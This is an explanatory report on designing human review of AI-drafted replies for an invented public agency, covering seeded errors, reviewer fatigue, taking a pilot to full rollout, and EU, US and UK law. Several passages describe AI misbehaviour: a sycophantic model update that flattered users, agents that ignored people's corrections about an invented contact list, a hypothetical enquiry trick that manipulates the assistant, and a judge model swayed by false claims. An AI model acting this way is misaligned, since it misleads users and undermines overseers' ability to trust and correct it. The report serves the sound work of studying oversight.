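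Seeds must also resemble real errors, or the agency will measure only how well clerks spot seeds. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected threats. The screeners thought 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Familiar seeds are a problem too. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' scores rose over the four years, perhaps partly because they had seen the same pictures before. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest pictures when the average score approaches 90%.

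It is just as easy to make written errors too obvious. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in research papers. The first set of errors was so basic that the models quickly caught nearly all of them. Making harder errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. The agency could likewise delete the sentence about a fee waiver from an otherwise correct reply.

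Complaints and audits of approved replies are better sources of seeded errors than drafts that clerks rejected, which show the errors they already catch. Staff could also run the assistant on an old briefing pack and use the mistakes it makes as seeds. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems are likely to make errors that don't resemble human ones, so a manager who invents seeds may test for the wrong errors.

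The false-alarm rate matters as well as the catch rate, because a clerk who rejected every draft would catch every planted error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, the agency's clerks would catch fewer than two of the four wrong drafts in a day's 400 and question about 40 good ones.

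A screener who misses a projected gun lets nothing dangerous onto the plane, because the gun exists only on the screen, but a clerk who misses a seeded error will approve a wrong letter. The agency should base its seeds on closed enquiries, remove the real addresses, and set its mail system to block anything labelled as a seed, even if the clerk approves it. Staff should test that block before they use the first seed. They should also keep seeds out of case records and any examples developers use to improve the assistant.

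Reading 40 seeds takes clerks only two hours a month, but preparing them at half an hour each would take 20 hours. Seeding can also fail if managers turn clerks' scores on the seeds into a target. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which gives screeners a reason to learn what projected threats look like. Clerks should know that the agency uses seeds, but they should have nothing to gain from spotting the fakes and skimming the rest.

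### Changing how reviewers decide

Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's should weaken anchoring, but it doesn't remove it. The physicians who used CORA answered first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, participants made their own estimate first, then gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. That weighting can be reasonable when both estimates are equally reliable, but it lets a bad estimate change the final answer a lot.

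The experts in *EduPanel* were less willing to change their ratings. They revised 21% after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI rating, so they were fairly hard to mislead but also made little use of good advice.

Judging first takes a lot of time. At ten minutes per reply, writing all 400 before looking at the drafts would take 67 hours a day, and the agency would have no use for the assistant. To save time, the clerk could write down only the fact on which the reply depends, such as the deadline, before the draft appears. This seems sensible but is untested, and it will fail if she writes down the date she remembers from yesterday's drafts.

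Managers could also show reviewers the evidence before the recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared two kinds of AI support in an experiment with 290 people. One recommended an answer, while the other helped people test possible answers against the evidence. People performed equally well with both, but those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to decide, and so made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible to this as novices. An agency that compared two screen designs only on overall accuracy could miss such a difference.

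The agency's screen could therefore show the enquiry and the current rule before the draft. The rule should come from the official page, with its date, because a quotation from the assistant's briefing pack would repeat any mistake in the pack. Developers would have to build and maintain the link to that page. Even then, evidence on the screen helps only if the clerk reads it, and it can't supply a fact missing from the source.

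Requiring a reason for each approval makes approving a draft take effort, as rejecting one already does. Mitchell and colleagues include asking reviewers what assumption an approval rests on among their proposals, but they did not test it. If each reason took 20 seconds, the agency would spend more than two hours a day on them, and clerks would soon be pasting in a stock phrase such as "checked against guidance". It would be better to have clerks select the sentence in the rule that supports the deadline, and only for replies where a wrong deadline could cost somebody money.

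A second review adds less when both clerks lack the same information. If one clerk catches 70% of errors and another independently catches 70% of the rest, together they catch 91%. But suppose that 20 of every 100 errors depend on a fact neither clerk can see, and each independently catches 70 of the other 80. Together they will then catch only about 79. The second review costs as much as the first, and it is more useful if the second clerk has better information, such as access to the appeals system.

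The second clerk also shouldn't know what the first decided, and she must read some drafts that the first approved. Otherwise, the agency will repeat the weakness in Doctronic's results, where second physicians saw only the renewals that the first had questioned.

### Changing the work

Reviewers may not do the job managers think they assigned. In the grading workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, most of the 12 participants began by regrading the tests themselves and comparing their results with the AI's. One complained that "you still had to read everything". Another went back to old grading habits because of how the answers were formatted.

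Marking a test again was a reasonable way to start, since it gives an independent answer, but the participants had too little time to do it properly for every answer. When they designed their own screens, two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests, and one separated finding errors from fixing them. The researchers didn't measure whether these designs would help people catch more errors. Leaving out the accept button could suit an auditor looking for patterns, but it wouldn't work for a clerk who has to approve every letter.

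The evidence on breaks and workload is better, though it comes from airports. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a laboratory study in which 71 screeners inspected images for an hour. Some took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and others worked straight through. Breaks made no difference to detection, but the screeners who worked without them reported more distress.

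Buser also ran a four-month trial at an airport, in which one group of screeners could inspect images for up to an hour and stop whenever they felt tired. They averaged about 35 minutes. Their detection rate fell over a session only when they were looking at many images a minute. Because tired screeners could stop early, the trial may understate the decline in people who have to continue. Still, the results suggest that slowing the pace matters more than adding breaks to a rushed shift. For the agency, this means limiting how many drafts each clerk reviews and letting the rest wait on a busy day. The limit means slower replies or more staff, and it fails if managers quietly raise it whenever a backlog builds.

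Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers between tasks and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI. There is little direct evidence for either measure. The Polish doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI after their centres introduced it, yet their detection rate in those procedures fell, so occasional unaided work may not be enough to protect a skill. The agency should have clerks write some replies unaided and compare the quality of those replies with the ones they wrote before the pilot, to check whether the practice works.

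Incentives probably matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had recruited online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing a task from their own job found weaker bias or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to review carefully. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in difficulty, and the physicians who followed bad advice from CORA were answering questions in their own field.

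A reviewer can also benefit from approving too much. Mitchell and colleagues advise against giving oversight to anyone who benefits from approval. At the agency, this would rule out the team that bought the assistant and anyone with a target for drafts cleared. Independent reviewers cost more and may know the work less well. Making reviewers independent also achieves little if they report to a manager who has already promised that the pilot will succeed.

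Reviewers should also be able to stop the pilot without penalty. A clerk who finds the same wrong deadline in three drafts knows about the fault before anyone else, but if she needs her manager's permission to act, other clerks may approve the same error while she waits. I expect this authority to help, but Mitchell and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues argue for it without testing it in a trial. It will sometimes lead to unnecessary stops, and it will fail if the clerk who stops the assistant has to clear the resulting backlog herself.

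### Monitoring the reviewers

Software can record how long reviewers take, how often they object and which sources they open. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using these signals to detect fading attention, but each signal also has an innocent explanation, as the table shows for the agency.

| Signal | What may have gone wrong | How the signal can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk spends no longer on complex drafts than on simple ones | She is skimming | She may know the complex rules well; a long time may mean that she left the draft open over lunch |
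| She rejects fewer drafts each month | She has stopped objecting | The assistant may have improved |
| She approves 100 drafts in a row | She is approving out of habit | There may have been nothing to reject |
| She opens fewer sources | She has stopped checking | She may remember the rule; opening a page is also not the same as reading it |
| She reports high confidence | Nothing, apparently | She may be confident because she hasn't noticed the error |

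Approval streaks are especially easy to misread. If 1% of drafts are wrong, a clerk who reads 100 a day and catches every error will have nothing to reject on 37% of days. An alarm that went off after 100 consecutive approvals would mostly flag her for approving correct drafts.

Many systems measure review time from when a draft arrives to when somebody approves it. Most of that time may be spent in a queue, as was probably the case in the study of AI-written code, so a longer review time isn't a reliable sign of more careful reading. Reviewers' confidence is also unreliable, since the programmers who failed to fix silent defects were usually confident that they had succeeded.

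These signals are most useful for deciding which reviews to check. If a clerk's reviews get faster and her rejections fall, the agency can have someone reread a sample of her approvals. If they find no problems, she has probably just become good at the job. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people will adapt to whatever managers measure. For example, a minimum of two minutes per draft would produce many reviews lasting just over two minutes.

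### Automatic checks and second models

Software can check every draft, including the ones no clerk has time to read properly. A simple program can compare each deadline with an official list, test each link and confirm that the letter mentions the right form. It won't miss errors through fatigue, but it will find only the kinds of errors it was written to detect.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) examines 22 incidents in a working AI agent system. People found about 70% of them by looking at the output as a user would. Tests and automatic checks caught almost none of the plausible-looking failures. In an audit of past incidents, such checks would have blocked 87% of repeats but prevented no new kinds of failure. A newer automatic observer, which looks for known patterns every day, missed all four incidents that the researchers had held back to test it.

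These are small numbers from one system, but they suggest that when a clerk finds an outdated deadline, developers should add a check for it so that clerks can focus on new errors. The checks also need testing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes adding a case that no honest system could pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This takes little work, but it catches cheating and leaked answers better than ordinary blind spots.

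A second AI model can look for less predictable errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that different models caught surprisingly different errors, which is a good reason to combine them. But the test didn't count false alarms, and even a group of models may all miss the same kind of error. If the agency's assistant and its checker read the same outdated briefing pack, both will accept last year's deadline. Using a model from another company won't help unless it has a better source.

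The second model should work without seeing the first model's verdict. According to *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false claim about an earlier check can change an AI judge's decision even when the judge can inspect the evidence itself. Telling the judge to ignore such claims is an imperfect solution because it can also remove helpful corrections. Similarly, the clerk should decide before she sees the second model's result, because a green tick beside the draft would give her another recommendation to follow.

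False alarms can offset much of the value of a second model. Suppose four of the agency's 400 daily drafts are wrong, clerks catch 70% of them, and the second model flags 60% of the errors they miss. It will stop about 0.7 more errors a day. If it also flags 5% of correct drafts, clerks will spend an hour a day rechecking about 20 of them. The second check may be worthwhile for replies about benefits but not for those about opening hours.

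### A review design for the agency

The agency's four clerks have a combined 1,440 productive minutes a day. Reading the 400 drafts takes 1,200, leaving 240 for everything else. The table shows how I would use them, assuming 60 of the day's replies concern eligibility, deadlines or money.

| Choice | Reason | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---:|
| Each clerk reviews about 100 drafts, and any excess waits | Screeners missed more when they worked for a long time at a fast pace | 1,200 |
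| The agency plants two seeds | Managers get a catch rate from 40 seeds a month | 6 |
| For the 60 serious replies, the clerk notes the key fact before seeing the draft | This should weaken anchoring where errors do most harm | 60 |
| Each clerk writes two replies before seeing the drafts | Clerks get practice, and the agency gets independent answers to compare with the assistant's | 80 |
| A second clerk reads 20 approved drafts, chosen at random, before they go out | She may find kinds of error that nobody thought to seed | 60 |
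| A second model checks the 60 serious replies after the clerk has decided | It may catch some errors the clerk missed, with only about three false alarms a day | 9 |
| **Total** | | **1,415** |

The remaining 25 minutes are for recording and discussing faults. Clerks should spread the unaided writing and second reviews through the day to break up the long spells of reading drafts. They should also take a short break at least every 40 minutes or so, which is roughly when Buser's screeners said it became difficult to continue. Those screeners were examining X-rays rather than letters, so the agency should adjust the interval if clerks find that another suits them better.

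The second review will find few errors. If 1% of drafts are wrong and clerks catch 70% of those errors, the 400 approved drafts that a second clerk reads in a month will contain about one error. The agency should put these drafts in her ordinary queue, so that she doesn't read them more carefully than usual or assume that a colleague has already checked them.

Someone outside both the clerks' team and the team that bought the assistant should prepare the seeds and report the results. Managers should see only the team's catch rate, while each clerk sees her own results privately, because ten seeds a month are too few to judge her. Any clerk should be able to immediately stop the assistant from answering on one topic, such as school transport, without stopping the whole pilot. She has less reason to hesitate because a smaller stop disrupts less work. Restarting should require a written explanation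 from someone who has checked the fix.

The agency also needs to decide in advance which monthly results should trigger action. It could cut the number of drafts per clerk and investigate if the team catches 22 or fewer of the 40 seeds. If the true catch rate is still 70%, this will happen by chance in only about 3% of months. If the rate has fallen to 50%, the rule will detect the fall in about 79% of months. Managers should keep the difficulty of the seeds roughly constant across months, since otherwise they could mistake the effect of a harder batch for reviewer fatigue.

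## What does a successful pilot leave unknown about wider rollout?

Suppose the invented agency runs its pilot this way for three months and the results are good. The assistant gets 1.35% of drafts wrong, clerks catch 70% of the seeded errors and nobody complains. Managers then want to extend the assistant's use to every office, which would mean 4,000 enquiries a day. But a rollout can change all the conditions that produced these results: one version of the assistant, one mix of enquiries and a few clerks who knew that managers were studying their work.

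Public health researchers have measured how much a pilot's benefits can shrink in a larger trial. *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases* (Beets, Weaver and colleagues, 2020) compared 39 pilots of childhood obesity programmes with larger trials of the same or similar programmes. When specialists delivered the pilot but ordinary staff delivered the larger trial, the benefit shrank by about a third of a standard deviation. It shrank by about as much when the pilot gave staff more support than the larger trial did, or was shorter. When specialists delivered both, the benefit hardly changed.

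An agency can't apply those figures to AI, but it can use the same remedy. Investigators interviewed for *Early-stage studies to larger-scale trials* suggested running pilots under the conditions of the later trial, for example by having teachers deliver the pilot if teachers will eventually deliver the programme. For the agency, this means running the pilot with ordinary clerks who have ordinary workloads.

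### How each difference affects the result

Most differences between a pilot and a rollout make the pilot look better, but not all of them do.

| In the pilot | Usual effect | How the effect can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers use the assistant | It looks more useful | Keen users may try harder tasks |
| Most cases are easy | The error rate looks lower | Managers may choose hard cases on purpose |
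| Reviewers are motivated and know that managers are watching | The catch rate looks higher | Nervous reviewers may reject more correct drafts, which lowers the agreement rate |
| Few users are hostile | The assistant looks safer | Testers may attack it deliberately |
| There are more reviewers per case | The catch rate looks higher | The agency may hire more reviewers later |
| The period is short | Rare errors and habituation may not appear | Staff are still learning, so benefits may look smaller |
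| Developers later change the model or prompt | The result may be too good or too bad for the new version | – |

Evidence that volunteers distort pilot results is limited. In its Copilot pilot, the Department for Business and Trade found no significant difference in satisfaction between volunteers and randomly chosen staff. However, only 32% of participants returned the diary used to measure satisfaction, and satisfied users can still overlook errors. Beets and colleagues compared 39 pilots with the larger trials that followed. They found no clear drop in effects when the pilot had an unrepresentative audience, but only three of the 39 pairs had this problem.

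Leaving out whole groups of staff is probably more serious. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) gave 3,549 Copilot licences to volunteers and staff nominated by colleagues. All worked in central offices, so the trial provides little evidence about how Copilot would suit Jobcentre staff who advise claimants. After the evaluation fieldwork, the department gave all staff a free version of Copilot that could not use departmental data. Most staff therefore received a version that the evaluation did not cover.

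Hostile users are hard to study in a small pilot because few people have learned how to manipulate the assistant. After a rollout, someone might discover that adding "your colleague has already confirmed I qualify" to an enquiry produces a favourable draft, and post the trick online. The pilot's error rate can't predict the effect, because people will have changed how they write enquiries. The agency should pay testers to look for such tricks before it expands the pilot.

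### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose the assistant gets 1% of routine cases and 8% of unusual ones wrong. In the pilot, 5% of cases are unusual:

*95% × 1% + 5% × 8% = 1.35%*

The rollout adds offices that handle more complicated enquiries, so 25% of cases are unusual:

*75% × 1% + 25% × 8% = 2.75%*

The assistant's error rate has doubled, although it is no worse at either kind of case. If clerks also catch a smaller share of the errors, the number of wrong replies sent per 400 will more than double. In the pilot, 5.4 of every 400 drafts are wrong and clerks miss 30% of those, so 1.6 wrong replies go out. In the rollout, about 11 of every 400 drafts are wrong. If busier clerks catch only 50% of those, 5.5 wrong replies will go out, more than three times as many as in the pilot.

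Managers can correct for case mix if they record error rates separately for unusual cases and all others, and estimate how many unusual cases the new offices will send. But a pilot of 1,000 cases would include only about 50 unusual ones. If four of those were wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate on unusual cases would run from about 2% to 19%, and the forecast error rate for the rollout would range from 1.3% to 5.6%. If the agency deliberately collected 200 unusual cases and found 16 errors, the forecast range would narrow to about 2% to 4%.

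*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this problem. In the model, an AI system's knowledge has gaps of different sizes, and the system makes larger errors in larger gaps. An evaluation that samples every gap equally makes the system look reliable, but a worker's task is more likely to fall into a large gap because large gaps cover more ground. If the standard deviation of gap sizes equals their average, workers get only half the improvement the evaluation shows. Nobody has measured these gaps in the agency's assistant, but the model explains how managers and staff can disagree in good faith about whether a tool works.

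### When the model changes

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The fault was clear by Sunday, two days after the rollout finished.

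OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The small user test also relied partly on those ratings, so it was poorly suited to finding this fault. The agency could make the same mistake if it tuned its assistant on clerks' approvals and then judged the new version by its agreement rate.

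### When output grows faster than review

The best evidence on what happens to review after a large rollout comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests (proposed code changes). By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the figure in early 2025.

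Part of that increase may have had other causes. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which compares developers with coworkers in the same month, is that AI raised output 1.46 times. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the gains then grew with use. A short pilot could therefore underestimate both the benefits and the burden on reviewers.

After the mandate, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. At those rates, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the company deliberately let some code through without human approval.

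He and colleagues describe the merge rate, the share of pull requests that developers accepted into the code, as essentially flat, although a footnote reports a fall from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, earlier changes declined slightly. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have reverted more code if the company had begun accepting a lot that immediately broke its product.

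Flat rates can't show that reviewers were catching as many defects as before. The merge rate is a kind of agreement rate, so it can stay high because reviewers are checking less. The revert rate counts only the faulty changes that somebody notices and decides to undo. Suppose 2% of changes have a serious defect and developers find and revert half of them. If the defect rate doubles to 4% and they find and revert only a quarter, reverts will still be 1% of changes. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Measuring any decline would require independent reviewers to inspect random samples of accepted code from before and after the mandate.

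### Oversight saturation

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls it "oversight saturation" when AI agents produce more than people can properly oversee. The report warns that this can begin long before any specific failure gets through.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as an inequality:

*number of outputs × time to review each one properly ≤ reviewers' available time*

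Suppose the agency's volume rises from 400 drafts a day to 600. Its four clerks can still clear the queue if they spend 2.4 minutes on each draft instead of three, so managers see no backlog. If 1% of drafts are wrong and the clerks catch 50% of those instead of 70%, the number of wrong replies sent rises from 1.2 a day to three. The first complaint about a missed deadline may not arrive for weeks.

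Using several agents can make the problem much worse. Suppose one agent classifies each enquiry, another finds the person's record, a third drafts a reply and a fourth schedules any follow-up. The original 400 enquiries would produce 1,600 outputs, and reviewing each for even one minute would take nearly 27 hours, more than the clerks' 24.

Agents can also treat each other's mistakes as evidence. Reid and colleagues describe four agents organising an event in 2025. One invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A pilot that tests each agent separately would miss this kind of failure, so the agency should test them together and repeat the test when it adds another agent.

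Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when the work exceeds it. Exceeding that limit is a better warning sign than complaints.

### When the low-risk label is wrong

A pilot can also go well because the worst plausible error has not happened yet, or because nobody thought of it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that misconfigured tests had reached the systems of three real organisations, although tests that use only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk.

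People may also start using a system for more serious purposes. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Someone who gets a helpful answer from the agency about opening hours may next ask whether to stop paying rent while a benefit claim is pending. If the hard stops cover only the topics in the original pilot, the assistant may answer that question too.

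Errors that staff can reverse in a pilot can become irreversible in practice at a larger scale. If the agency sent 4,000 replies a day and one in twenty gave a wrong deadline, it would have 4,000 replies to correct after 20 working days, and its staff might not reach everyone before the real deadline. Before each expansion, managers should work out the worst plausible error again with staff who know the new cases, instead of copying the old risk assessment.

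### How to carry evidence into a rollout

The safest way to expand is in stages, with a new gate at each stage. The agency could first double the volume without adding topics, then add one new topic at the same volume. If it did both at once and errors rose, managers wouldn't know which change had caused them. The gate for a new topic should use cases from that topic, because 1,000 good replies about opening hours are weak evidence that the system can handle questions about grants. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) describes a public education project that held back a working system because its training data covered too few of the settings in which people would use it.

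The agency needs to review the system again after each change to the model or prompt, because even two systems with similar accuracy may need different amounts of human checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The agency should also require its supplier to announce changes in advance, so that it knows when a new review is needed.

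Random audits should continue after the rollout. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that people usually learn whether an AI was right only when they follow its advice. A clerk who wrongly rejects a good draft may never find out, so auditors should check rejected drafts as well as approved ones. For example, auditors could check 400 random drafts a month, before any corrections, and raise an alarm if they find at least ten errors. If they recognise every error, an assistant with the pilot's error rate of 1.35% will trigger the alarm by chance in about 5% of months. An assistant with an error rate of 2.75% will trigger it in about two-thirds of months.

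A comparison group helps separate the assistant's effect from everything else that changes. DWP compared Copilot users with similar staff who had no licence and estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. An earlier trial across 12 government departments, without a comparison group, had put the saving at 26 minutes. The trials covered different people, so the comparison group may not explain the gap, and both relied on what staff reported. The agency could do better by choosing at random which offices get the assistant first. It probably can't install the assistant everywhere on the same day, so this would add little work.

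The agency also needs an agreed way to reverse the rollout. OpenAI had its previous model available, yet the full rollback took around 24 hours. Writing 4,000 replies a day by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 111 clerks, so a rollback may instead mean restoring the previous version or returning one topic to pre-release review. Managers should decide who can order a rollback and rehearse it before they expand.

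### The case for moving quickly

These precautions take time, and people can't benefit from a useful tool until it is approved. If all 3,549 licence holders at DWP saved 19 minutes a day, delaying a rollout to another group of the same size by a month would forgo savings of more than 22,000 hours. Those savings are self-reported and may not improve productivity, but delay still has a downside, and a manager who considers only the assistant's errors will always have a reason to delay.

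A long pilot can also delay learning. OpenAI says that real use helps it spot subtle problems that its tests miss. A small, well-monitored rollout that can be quickly reversed may reveal more than another three months of carefully chosen cases. This argument is strong for mistakes that people notice and can undo, but much weaker for wrong refusals that nobody reports.

Some human review also adds almost nothing. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that excessive oversight reduces the benefit of delegating work and can make the remaining review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly argues that a safeguard that sends a person 500 requests a day involves more oversight than one that sends five, but can protect people less because of approval fatigue. That paper's results come from modelling, not from tests on people.

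Suppose 340 of the agency's 400 daily drafts concern simple matters such as opening hours, and audits show that 0.1% of these are wrong. Reading all 340 takes clerks 17 hours a day. If they catch 70% of the errors, they stop about one wrong reply every four days, so stopping each one takes about 71 hours of reading. The agency should release those replies without prior approval, audit a random sample, and give the clerks more time for the 60 replies on serious matters.

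## What does the law require of human review, and who answers for a missed error?

Lawmakers mostly leave messages about opening hours alone and ask for human involvement when a decision affects someone's rights, health or income. The invented agency would draw a similar line if it stopped approving its 340 simple replies in advance and kept its clerks for the 60 serious ones. But lawmakers rarely ask for proof that the reviewer catches errors, and it is often unclear who should answer for the ones the reviewer misses.

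### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 contains the EU AI Act's main rule on human review. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers (the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own names) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

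Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since the physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed AI advice even after training on how to question it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticise the uneven split of responsibility between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The awareness duty falls on providers, but automation bias also depends on working conditions that only the deployer controls, such as how many cases a reviewer gets each day. They want technical standards to reflect the research on automation bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

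Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum catch rate or review time per case. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

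As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. CMS, a law firm, attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their older systems into line, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

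Most low-risk uses will stay outside Article 14 even then. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system is high-risk if it is part of a product that needs an independent safety assessment, or if its use is on the Act's list, which covers parts of hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration. A listed use can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk and does a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task. Freshfields, another law firm, gives the example of sorting documents into predefined categories. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption doesn't cover AI that profiles people.

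Adding a reviewer does not make a system exempt. The Commission's draft guidelines, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), rule out reclassifying a system as low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". This is the right rule, because otherwise a company could hire someone to approve results without checking them and so escape the duty to make oversight effective. The agency's assistant might be exempt if it sorted benefit applications by topic, but it would probably be high-risk if it assessed who qualified, even with a clerk approving every result.

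Organisations with low-risk systems still have to support their staff's understanding of AI. But under the amended Article 4, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Special rules for pilots

The EU and the US government both have rules for testing AI systems whose errors could do serious harm. In the EU, a company can develop and test its system in a regulatory sandbox, under a plan agreed with a national authority. It can also test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox before putting it on the market. In the United States, Vought's memorandum of April 2025 exempts some federal pilots of high-impact AI from the usual safeguards.

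| | EU sandbox | EU real-world test outside a sandbox | US federal pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who approves it** | A national authority | A national authority, though 30 days' silence usually counts as approval | The agency's own chief AI officer |
| **Time limit** | Set in the plan | Six months, with one possible extension of six more | "Limited", with no figure |
| **Choice for the people affected** | Depends on the plan | Informed consent, and withdrawal at any time | Opting in and out, where possible |
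| **Main relief** | No fines under the AI Act for companies that follow the plan and official guidance in good faith | The test does not count as putting the system on the market | The usual safeguards apply only where practicable |

Each EU country must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned. As in Utah, companies get relief from regulators but remain liable for damage to others. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* also lets authorities suspend a test if a serious risk can't be reduced. Article 58 requires the Commission to set common rules for sandboxes, and Article 59 allows some reuse of personal data in them to develop systems that serve the public interest.

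At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that it complies with the Act. Other authorities must take the report "positively into account", but the public sees it only if the company and the authority both agree. If the report gives an agreement rate but no catch rate, errors that reviewers missed count as agreement and could help the company get its system approved.

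According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 60*, a test outside a sandbox is automatically approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. This prevents a slow authority from blocking a useful test, but it also means that a test can begin without any official having read the plan. Under *Article 61*, people must give informed consent before they take part. The text on Springlex adds that the company must tell them how to ask for the AI's decision to be reversed or disregarded. That safeguard is useful if the AI wrongly refuses a grant that an official can still pay, but less useful to a rejected job applicant after someone else has started the job.

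The US exemption is looser. Vought ordinarily requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, train its operators, monitor it, and offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal when appropriate. Agencies must also complete an impact assessment. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. In an exempt pilot, the agency itself judges how much of this is practicable.

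An agency would do well to keep the signature and the appeal even when it claims the exemption. Neither needs much time or technology, and the agency knows least about the system's errors during a pilot. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a carelessly run pilot would need another legal ground to sue.

### When a human step counts as meaningful

Data protection law already applies to many pilots. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. An organisation can also avoid the restriction by involving a person, which gives it a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer does nothing. European regulators responded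 with guidance that token review isn't enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The bank could not explain the score to the woman, and if only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty under Article 22 to explain it either.

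The ruling matters for pilots because putting a person at the end of the process may not be enough to make the decision a human one. If officials refuse nearly everyone whom an AI system scores poorly, the score may count as the decision, and the company that produced it may have to answer for it. The Court did not say what percentage of refusals would be enough. An official who follows 97% of recommendations may have weighed each one and found it sound, so the agreement rate cannot settle the legal question, and it does not measure accuracy either.

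The UK now has a more permissive rule. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, and says it took effect on 5 February 2026. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* explains that stricter rules remain for decisions that use special category data, such as health information.

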